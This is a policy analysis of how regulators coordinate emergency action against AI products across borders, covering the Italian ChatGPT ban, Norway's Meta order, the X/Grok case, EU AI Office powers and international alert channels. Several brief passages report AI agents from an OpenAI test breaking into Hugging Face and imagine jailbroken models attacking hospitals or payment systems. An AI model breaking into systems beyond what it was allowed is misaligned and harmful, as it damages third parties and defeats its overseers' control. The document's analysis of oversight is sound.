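On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A data breach ten days earlier had drawn the Garante's attention, and it objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no recognised European office at the time, so the one-stop-shop did not apply and the Garante could act without anyone's permission. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

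Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine requirements, and Garante promised to suspend the order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. These included a clear privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data for training, and an age question for Italian users. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

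No other European country followed Italy in banning ChatGPT. Regulators in Germany and Ireland asked their Italian colleagues about the grounds for the ban, and Canada opened an investigation, according to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023). On 13 April 2023, the European Data Protection Board created a task force to coordinate the national cases. Its report came 13 months later and contained only preliminary views.

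The ban still had some effect abroad, because OpenAI offered people across the EU a new form for keeping their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian software developers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. A short ban on a hosted model in one country can thus disrupt work without keeping determined users away for long.

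In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros for its conduct around the launch. By then Ireland had become OpenAI's lead authority, having recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened the penalty case. In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine. It held that the Garante had lawfully started the case but should have passed it to Ireland as soon as Ireland became the lead authority. The Garante had argued that breaches already over by February 2024 remained Italy's to handle, but the court found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently.

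PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the Rome court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Establish, Then Escape*, by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and argues that the ruling leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when companies launched such products. OpenAI probably did not set out to change its regulator, since it says it created the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. But if other courts agree with Rome, a company under investigation could deliberately change its regulator by opening an office elsewhere in Europe.

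The emergency order achieved more than the penalty case. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026.

### Meta: 126 days from one country to thirty

Norway's case against Meta is the fullest test of Article 66. The EDPB overruled a more lenient draft by the DPC, which then decided on 31 December 2022 that Meta could not use its contract with users as the legal ground for tracking their behaviour to target advertising. Meta had three months to comply, and on 5 April 2023 it switched most of this tracking to another ground, its own "legitimate interests".

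Other regulators quickly doubted that this was lawful. At first they left the matter to the leader, and Norway's regulator even declined a meeting with Meta because the case was Ireland's. The chronology attached to Data Protection Commission's *Enforcement Notice* (2023) shows how that patience ran out:

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Norway asks Ireland for a temporary ban |
| 2 June | Ireland replies on a form with the box for "cannot comply" ticked, which it later calls a mistake |
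| 13 June | Ireland says it will wait for a ruling from the EU's top court |
| 11 July | Ireland provisionally finds that Meta has not complied |
| 14 July | Norway bans the practice in Norway for three months |
| 18 August | Ireland confirms its finding but prefers to give Meta time to switch to asking for consent |
| 26 September | Norway asks the Board for a measure covering the whole EEA |
| 27 October | The Board tells Ireland to impose a ban |
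| 10 November | Ireland does so, with effect a week later |

The general ban took effect 126 days after Norway's. Norway asked the Board after 74 days, the Board took 31 more, Ireland took the full 14 it was allowed, and Meta got 7 to comply. If Norway had asked the Board on the day of its own order and the other steps had taken as long as they did, the general ban would have taken effect after 52 days.

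Norway's order could not last until the general ban began. It ran from 4 August to 3 November, which left Norwegians without its protection for two weeks.

Ireland had arguments on its side. The DPC told Norway that it could not impose an immediate ban while it was still assessing Meta's proposal to ask for consent, and it regarded the request to the Board as an attempt to discipline it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Norwegian Decision Banning Behavioral Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* called Norway's order a misuse of the urgency procedure. This criticism has some merit, since the tracking was years old and nothing had suddenly become more dangerous in July.

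The Board replied that continuing it exposed people to serious and irreparable harm. It also found that Ireland had not properly answered Norway's request in time, which creates a presumption of urgency under the GDPR. A presumption like this is useful in any lead authority arrangement, because the other authorities can prove that the leader missed a deadline much more easily than that it is biased.

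The procedure remains rare. EDPB's *Urgent Binding decision of the Board (Art. 66)* lists one other such decision, from 2021, when Hamburg's regulator wanted final measures against Facebook over WhatsApp data and the Board refused to order any.

### X: the leader acts by itself

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took X to the High Court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. It was the first time the DPC had used its power to ask a judge to suspend data processing when the need is urgent. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X made the commitment permanent on 4 September and the case ended, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

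X's promise covered the whole EEA from the first day, so no other regulator had to do anything. The lead authority was quick once it went to court, but by then X had been processing the posts for three months. The judge noted that X had not introduced safeguards until months after it started, and had not offered them to all users at once. Because the case ended in an agreement, no court decided whether the training was lawful.

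The same Irish regulator had been the obstacle in the Meta case a year earlier. By the time of the X case, it had new commissioners and the Board had publicly overruled it. X's training was also a new practice rather than the basis of an established business. Nobody can say which of these differences mattered most. The other 29 countries therefore depended for their protection on circumstances in Dublin that they could not control.

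| Case | First measure | General effect | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | China, 11 March 2019 | Almost worldwide, 13 March 2019 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | Italy, 30 March 2023 | No general ban | – |
| Meta's advertising | Norway, 14 July 2023 | EEA, 17 November 2023 | 126 |
| Grok's training data | Ireland, 8 August 2024 | EEA, the same day | 0 |

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX spread quickly from one country to the next because each country already had the power to act alone and two crashes had made the danger obvious. Meta's tracking caused no visible injuries, so regulators had less reason to hurry. A dangerous AI model could resemble either case. A model that had just helped someone attack a hospital would probably lose its defenders within days, while one whose abilities worried only a few specialists might stay available for as long as Meta's tracking continued.

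### A reform for ordinary cases

The EU has tried to speed up lead authorities. Regulation 2025/2518 gives national authorities common rules for handling complaints, an early way to settle simple ones, and a shared electronic file so that other authorities can see a case before the lead authority decides. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate, plus up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The law came into force in January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-border processing complaints* (2025).

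The law firm Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* says the old system led to "systematic failings", including long delays. The reform may well shorten these delays, but 15 months is too long for an emergency. The shared file could help more. If Norway could have read Ireland's working papers in May 2023, it would have known sooner whether a ban was coming.

### Who should lead when the home state has an interest?

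An AI developer's home state is the natural leader for the same reason the FAA is in aviation: it can question the engineers, inspect the computers and enforce an order the same day. But it also has the strongest reasons to be biased. Its economy gains from the company's sales, and its intelligence agencies may want to use the abilities that alarm everyone else. Security interests can also make a leader overreact, as some allies thought the US did with its order on Fable 5.

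The GDPR gives the lead to the country where a company has its main office. This does not remove the problem, because that country benefits from the company's jobs and taxes, and the company can choose which country it is. For general-purpose AI models, the EU gives the decision to the Commission instead of a national authority, but only countries that share a central body can do this.

A more practical arrangement would separate fact-finding from the decision. The home state would lead the technical investigation, and one or two foreign institutes would have the same access from the first day but would not need a veto. If foreign engineers had seen the FAA's risk analysis in December 2018, some might have questioned whether a new page in the flight manual was enough. The home state might refuse to share security secrets, but it could usually let a partner run the same tests on the model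 without revealing how it learned of the danger.

The agreement should also keep the same authority in the lead from the day a case opens. Otherwise a developer could do deliberately what OpenAI seems to have done by accident, and a change in a subsidiary's status could undo an emergency measure.

### When may others override the leader?

Other authorities need a way to act when the leader does not, and the simplest is a deadline after which they may take over. Suppose the leader stops a dangerous model within 2 days in 80 per cent of cases but takes 60 days in the rest, an average of 13.6 days. Halving its usual time to 1 day lowers the average only to 12.8 days. If its usual time stays at 2 days but the others may take over after 5 days, and need another 3 to apply a measure everywhere, the average falls to 3.2 days.

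These numbers are invented, but the cases support the same conclusion. The FAA's ordinary speed was adequate in 2024, and so was Ireland's in August 2024. The damage occurred when a leader had decided to wait.

Article 66 provides most of what an override for AI would need: a local measure, written reasons, an expiry date and a vote on whether to extend the measure to everyone. The Meta case suggests two changes. The national authority should request the vote when it issues its first order, which would have saved 74 days in that case. The order should also stay in force until the vote, so that it doesn't lapse if the board is slow.

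Many countries can override the lead authority on very little separate evidence, as happened with the vaccine pauses of 2021. By the evening of 12 March 2019, dozens of countries had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but most were reacting to the same two crashes and to one another. An override based on suspicion alone should therefore be short, and only regulators that have tested the AI model themselves should be able to impose a longer one.

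### Who decides on the return to service?

If the lead authority alone decides when a product may return to use, regulators who doubted that authority have to rely on it again when they trust it least. Letting each country decide separately avoids this, but a safe product can then stay banned somewhere for a year or more.

The MAX case suggests a compromise. The countries that overrode the leader would help design the test that the repaired product must pass, and would watch or repeat it. Each would then have a fixed time, perhaps two weeks for a hosted model, to lift its measure or publish a reason for keeping it. EASA could easily have met this requirement with its list of extra conditions, while China would have had to explain what it still thought was wrong with the aircraft.

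Joint tests of a hosted model are quick, but their results go out of date sooner than those for an aircraft. A developer can change a model the day after the test, while Boeing could not alter every MAX overnight. The agreement therefore has to specify which changes would require a new test.

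## What can the EU's AI Office order, and how quickly?

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, alone enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and its decisions apply in all 27 member states at once. Since August 2026, its procedural rules have let it ban a model from the EU market within days if the danger is urgent and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. The only formal steps it is publicly known to have taken so far are requests for information.

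### Why the Commission decides alone

activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the text that makes the Commission's powers over these models exclusive. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that this avoids the fragmentation of data protection law, under which 27 national authorities enforce the same rules with unequal resources and inconsistent results.

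National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work, but they cannot themselves restrict a general-purpose model under the Act. Data protection law gives them more freedom, and Norway used it to ban Meta's tracking within the country for three months while Ireland hesitated. A country that wanted to impose a similar ban on a general-purpose model would have to use a law other than the Act, as Italy did against ChatGPT in 2023.

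A single decision-maker raises fewer false alarms, but nobody else can act on a danger it overlooks. Suppose each authority has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly condemning a safe model and a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous one. If three authorities investigate independently and an order from any of them binds everyone, they will block a safe model about 6 per cent of the time and miss a dangerous one less than 1 per cent of the time. If the Commission alone decides, the figures are 2 and 20 per cent. To match the three authorities' detection rate, a central authority therefore has to be much better at spotting danger than a typical national one.

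### From an alert to a withdrawal

The Act provides for these steps:

1. A panel of independent scientists alerts the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level (Article 90).
2. The Commission asks the developer for documents and other information (Article 91).
3. The AI Office evaluates the model, with outside experts if the Commission appoints them (Article 92).
4. The Office and the developer discuss solutions in a "structured dialogue". The Commission can make the developer's promises binding.
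5. The Commission requests the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
6. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it.

An alert needs a majority of the panel, which has 60 members according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so at least 31 must agree. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). If the Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start once it has received everything.

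The Office can also act without an alert. It takes confidential reports from whistleblowers, and companies that build products on somebody else's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A company that finds a jailbreak in such a model therefore has an official place to report it, although the channel is meant for complaints about breaches of the Act, not for emergencies.

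To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, mentions access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which would make it harder for a dishonest developer to recognise them.

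### Which steps can the Commission skip?

| Step | Time fixed by law | Can the Commission skip it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the panel | Two weeks for the Office to respond | Yes |
| Information request | None; the Commission sets the deadline | Yes, when it investigates a systemic risk |
| Evaluation | None; the Commission sets the deadline for access | Yes before a withdrawal; no before a request to reduce a systemic risk |
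| Structured dialogue | None | Yes |
| Developer's reply before a fine | At least 21 days | No |

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act requires the AI Office to consult the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, before it evaluates a model. The Act sets no minimum time for the consultation, so it could in principle take only a few hours.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only has to be necessary and appropriate, according to the official text from the European Commission. On a literal reading, the Commission needs less evidence to ask for a model's withdrawal than to ask for a safeguard such as a better filter. A court might not accept that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

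Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate from information requests to evaluations to measures. This sequence is sensible in ordinary cases, but the AI Act does not require it before a withdrawal.

Developers of these models have a right to be heard. According to a recital at Springlex, they should have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's general market surveillance law. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore act first and hear them afterwards, as national authorities can.

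### A ban before the investigation

The 2026 procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on offering a model in the EU, before it opens a formal case. It can do this only when the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There must also be evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act (a *prima facie* infringement). The rules took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

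Suppose a bank shows the AI Office that a jailbreak lets a hosted model break into payment systems, and the Office reproduces the attack the same day. If the developer had never tested for such attacks, it would probably have breached its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission could ban the model that week. If the developer had tested carefully and the jailbreak was new, there might be no breach, in which case the Commission could only request a withdrawal under Article 93.

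The same gap affects older models, because developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Until then, one of those models could be dangerous without breaking any rule the Commission can enforce.

A developer could also challenge the interim power itself. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention it. The Commission created it in rules on evaluations and fines, which the Act allows it to adopt, and a court might find that such rules cannot add a power to ban a model. There is no public sign of such a challenge. In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that the draft rules needed "significant improvements".

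The provision sets no end date for an interim ban and does not require a vote by member states, unlike the rules for the Commission's emergency bans on consumer goods.

Weekends could also cause a delay. The American order against Fable 5 came on a Friday. If the Commission set a deadline on a Friday, it would start on Monday, because deadlines under the procedural rules start on the next working day. A ban would avoid this delay only if it took effect immediately, with no time for the developer to comply.

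### If the developer refuses

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His wording is a little stronger than Article 93, which lets the Commission *request* those steps. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

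Article 101 of the Act sets a single maximum fine for every offence, which artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives as 3 per cent of turnover. Christoph incorrectly gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent, for withholding information or access.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the highest fine would be €1.2 billion. Most large developers would probably withdraw a model rather than risk that, and their European customers would be reluctant to keep using it. But before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days for a reply, and a defiant developer could keep its model available throughout. The threat of a fine is also weak against a group that publishes an open-weight model and has no business in Europe.

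It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a developer for ignoring an interim ban. The Future of Life Institute lists four grounds for fines: breaching the Act, failing to answer an information request, refusing access, and refusing a measure under Article 93. An interim ban is based on the procedural rules, not Article 93. The Commission could still fine the developer if it later proved the suspected breach that led to the ban.

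### What the AI Omnibus added

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, gave the Office stronger powers over the finished AI systems it alone supervises, such as ChatGPT, than it has over models. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to keep data. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

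The Office can then order the company to comply. If the company does not, *Article 75c* allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €5.5 million a day for the company in the example. The penalties would take 219 days to reach €1.2 billion, but the company could stop them at any time by complying, which gives it a reason to act quickly. The Act's rules on models appear to provide only for single fines, although the procedural rules mention periodic penalties in passing.

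The stronger powers would be of limited use in an emergency. They apply when a system breaks the Act, and until December 2027 that mostly means a prohibited practice or a missing label. An order against ChatGPT would also not affect the thousands of other products that can run on the same model. The Commission still needs the weaker powers in Article 93 to address a danger in the model itself.

The Omnibus also requires the Office to tell a country's national authority before restricting a system there. The authority does not have to agree, so this should cause little delay.

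### A model inside a medical device

National authorities remain in charge of AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, even when one company makes both the device and the model. This division is part of what *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a "hybrid enforcement model".

For example, a German hospital's scanner might start to miss tumours after an update to the American model it uses. The German authority could act against the scanner under medical device law, but it might need information from the model's developer to find the cause. If the developer refused, the authority could ask the AI Office. The Office must then supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the European Commission's text of Article 75. Authorities can make such requests only about high-risk systems, and the rules for those in medical devices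 do not apply until August 2028.

If French and Polish scanners used the same model as the German one, each country's authority could withdraw a device, but only the Commission could act against the model. Germany could ask it to do so under Article 88, which sets no deadline for an answer. For AI systems that the Office itself supervises, the deadline is four months. A hospital that needs to know today whether to stop using its scanner cannot rely on either rule, so the German authority would probably do better to warn the other two directly and suspend the device while it waited.

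### Four months of questions

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal information requests |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms that more than 30 developers have received requests |
| 11 September | Its spokesperson says that it could recall models in extreme cases |
| 14 October | News emerges of its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
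| 16 November | The Office reports on its enforcement work to the Act's advisory forum |

Before August, the Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss risks and safeguards with a developer. The European Commission says the Office still regards them as "a first tool of choice" and turns to its formal powers when they are not enough.

The AI Office nonetheless used those powers within about three weeks, when it sent its first requests for information. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company may decline a simple request under the rules for AI systems, but a model's developer must supply the information under the European Commission's *Article 91*. Some letters concerned the safety of the most advanced models and others copyright,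 according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the summer's break-ins by their models. Bot Mutiny reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. It is unclear whether these requests were among the first letters. If they were, formal questions reached OpenAI 34 days after it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. For the first 12 of those days, the Commission had no power to compel an answer.

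Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely reason is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, while OpenAI was running an internal test and had not released one of the two models involved. If the Act does not cover the incidents, the Commission could not have used its interim power against the unreleased model, because there would have been no breach.

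*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's November meeting also covered recent incidents. By early December there was still no public report of a restriction, recall or fine. This is only weak evidence that the AI Office is timid, because enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also started without fines. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against several companies under that law within months but fined nobody in the first year.

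### A safety team of 38

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The safety team had little more than one person for each developer that received a letter.

Keeping two specialists on duty day and night for emergencies would take 336 hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. That is over a fifth of the safety team, and those people also have to read the developers' replies. The Office could probably handle one urgent case well, but it would struggle with two in the same week.

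The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the group Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Omnibus added to the Office's work. In it, the European Parliament and Council called for "adequate" resources but gave no number.

Outside experts could fill part of the gap. The Commission may keep a standing list of them or appoint members of the scientific panel without a new selection. It must first check each expert's ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months. Doing those checks before an emergency would save days. But few people are qualified to test the most advanced models, and many of those people presumably work for the developers.

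### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading developers that the Office supervises are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July, under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

The US government cannot single out a small country for pressure over a ban on an American model, because the decision belongs to the whole EU. But to prevent a ban, it has to persuade only one institution, the European Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. A Commission official who wanted to suspend a model might have to convince colleagues who were trying to avoid tariffs on European cars.

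There is no direct evidence that trade worries have held the Office back. It questioned American companies within weeks of Trump's threat. A ban that cost one of them revenue would be a harder test of whether the Office will act despite those worries. The Commission could defend such a ban more easily if it published its evidence and ran the same tests on European models, such as those of the French company Mistral.

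### Outside the EU

The Commission can remove a model from the EU market, but it cannot stop the developer from running that model elsewhere. If an agent using the model on a computer in Texas attacked a hospital in Lyon, a ban on selling the model in Europe would not stop the attack.

An order to fix a model may do more for people outside the EU than an order to withdraw it. A developer can comply with a withdrawal order by blocking European users. If ordered to fix the model, it will often find it cheaper to repair it once for everyone than to maintain a separate European version. Developers do not always make the repair for everyone, however, as X's partial fix to Grok showed in January.

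## How can governments that share no common law act together?

French officials who want to stop an AI agent running on a computer in Texas have to ask the US government for help, and no AI treaty obliges it to give any. Governments discussed this problem repeatedly in the second half of 2026. They produced declarations, planned exercises and announced an incident line between the United States and China, but by early December none of this had created a legal duty to warn another country about a dangerous model.

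### The G7 after the June shutdown

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the EU also attends. It has no formal powers and mainly coordinates its members' policies, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Its leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the American order took Fable 5 offline. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on the last day, a first according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto.

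G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme was meant to restore access, and nothing in the reports suggests that partners would also have learned why Washington thought the models were dangerous. The US government exempted its first trusted partners nine days later, and they were American organisations.

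The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on AI, which does not mention the scheme. The leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's risks further, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". In a passage on energy, they also call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". The United States agreed to that wording five days after restricting the export of Fable 5.

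G7 members usually keep promises of this kind. The G7 Research Group (2026) puts average compliance with the AI, quantum and digital commitments of the 2025 summit at 91 per cent, and American compliance at 84 per cent. But a government can easily keep a promise to hold discussions, so these figures are weak evidence of what it would do in an emergency.

The G7's digital ministers went a little further on 20 October. Akinai (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, summarises the Japanese government's translation of the chair's statement from their meeting. The statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. It also raises the option of a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's existing channels, including when a serious problem develops quickly, but the ministers did not decide to create one.

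A footnote to the statement lists four existing channels:

- a working group on digital policy and technology
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies
- a cyber expert group from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track

A jailbreak that helped criminals rob banks could concern all four. Without the high-level group, an official who received a warning would have to guess which channel to use and might send it to the wrong place, as happened when the Dutch tips about fipronil went to a detective instead of a food inspector.

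The finance channel has had the most practice. On 18 May, the cyber expert group completed a simulation of a large cyberattack on several G7 countries, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Less than four weeks later, when the US Treasury was handling the American response to Mythos, it already had a way to reach its foreign counterparts, but no public account mentions that anyone used it. In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 would also hold tabletop exercises on AI, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. Officials have not set a date.

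Canada wants a more permanent body. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts in September, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The board would evaluate models before their release, which could also help in an emergency because regulators would already have test results to compare with a new warning. Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies. The FSB cannot bind its members either, so it depends on peer pressure.

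### Shared alerts in the Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call, whose signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

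The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed as well. Neither list includes the United States, China, the EU, Google, Meta or xAI.

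The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential". They see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and "precursor signals of serious harm". Most reporting laws do not cover such signals. The irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May might have counted as one.

However, the signatories do not promise to send such alerts. They set no deadline and name no contact points, and on a permanent system they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks teeth. This criticism seems fair with regard to alerts.

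The developers made a firmer promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That promise would cover OpenAI's July test, in which one of the models was unreleased. But the developers did not promise to use the mechanisms when a foreign government asks.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

American officials announced plans for an AI incident line with China shortly before the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Neither country therefore took on a treaty obligation to report anything through the line.

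The line could be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company's test. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken them for an American intelligence operation and retaliated. Washington might have prevented this by quickly sending a message that a test had gone wrong and the company was shutting it down.

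Chinese officials would have reason to doubt such a message, since a government that had attacked on purpose would probably say the same. They could trust it more if it included details that helped them block the agents, such as the accounts and servers the agents were using. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to reveal these.

Older crisis hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain their naval movements to each other. In 2013, they agreed to use a similar link for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. That refusal supports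 the argument by Kelly and her colleagues that the American and Chinese governments need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

### The safety institutes and the United Nations

National AI safety and security institutes have had their own network since November 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare testing methods and have tested models together, so they are well placed to check another country's warning.

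AI safety institutes usually cannot act on their test results. As The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* explains, governments designed the institutes to give technical support, and developers voluntarily let them test models before release. Developers might stop if an institute could also punish them. Few countries have a formal procedure for passing an institute's findings to a regulator that can issue orders.

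The United Nations is the only body here that includes nearly every country. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If they meet that deadline with a treaty, they will still need time to ratify it. Chatham House considers such talks too slow for an emergency, but useful for agreeing on terms and limits beforehand. It suggests the UN's technology office could write a procedure for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty.

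| Channel | Who takes part | What they promise | Binding? | Anyone on call? | Used in an AI emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders and digital ministers | Seven countries and the EU | More discussion and information sharing | No | None announced | Talks on access after the June shutdown |
| G7 financial exercises | Finance ministries and central banks | Practice for AI incidents | No | None announced | No; one cyber simulation in May |
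| Paris Call | Nine governments and several companies | To work on alerts and evaluations | No | None announced | No known case |
| US–China incident line | Two governments | A way to discuss AI incidents | No | Planned | No known case |
| Institute network | Ten founding members | Joint research and testing | No | None announced | No known case |
| UN framework | Potentially all 193 members | Nothing yet | Not yet | No | No |

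The lack of people on call would be fairly cheap to fix. Each country would need the equivalent of four or five full-time staff to keep one officer on duty around the clock. The G7 countries and Russia set up a 24-hour network for computer crime in 1997. It now has more than 70 member countries, and police in one can contact another at any hour to have digital evidence preserved. An AI network could start by giving the officers in this network a list of people to call in an AI emergency.

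### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

Nuclear accidents are the closest precedent for a duty to warn other countries about a dangerous technology. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded at 1:23 am on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes ruled out a leak at Forsmark and asked the Soviet government, which at first denied knowing of an accident but announced one that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

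Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect on 27 October 1986. A state that is party to the treaty has these duties if an accident may send a significant amount of radiation into another country:

1. It must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and notify the IAEA itself.
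2. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then further information as it becomes available, such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements.
3. It must answer an affected country's questions promptly, as far as reasonably practicable.

Every party must also keep a contact point available at all times, whether or not it has had an accident.

The IAEA passes the information on, so countries don't need direct lines to one another. Linking every pair of the 193 UN members would take 18,528 lines (193 × 192 / 2), while linking each member to a central office would take 193.

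The treaty leaves a lot to each state. It requires states to report an accident "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours, and the state where the accident happens decides whether the release could matter abroad. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. No one can use the treaty to order a reactor shut, and each country chooses how to protect its own people.

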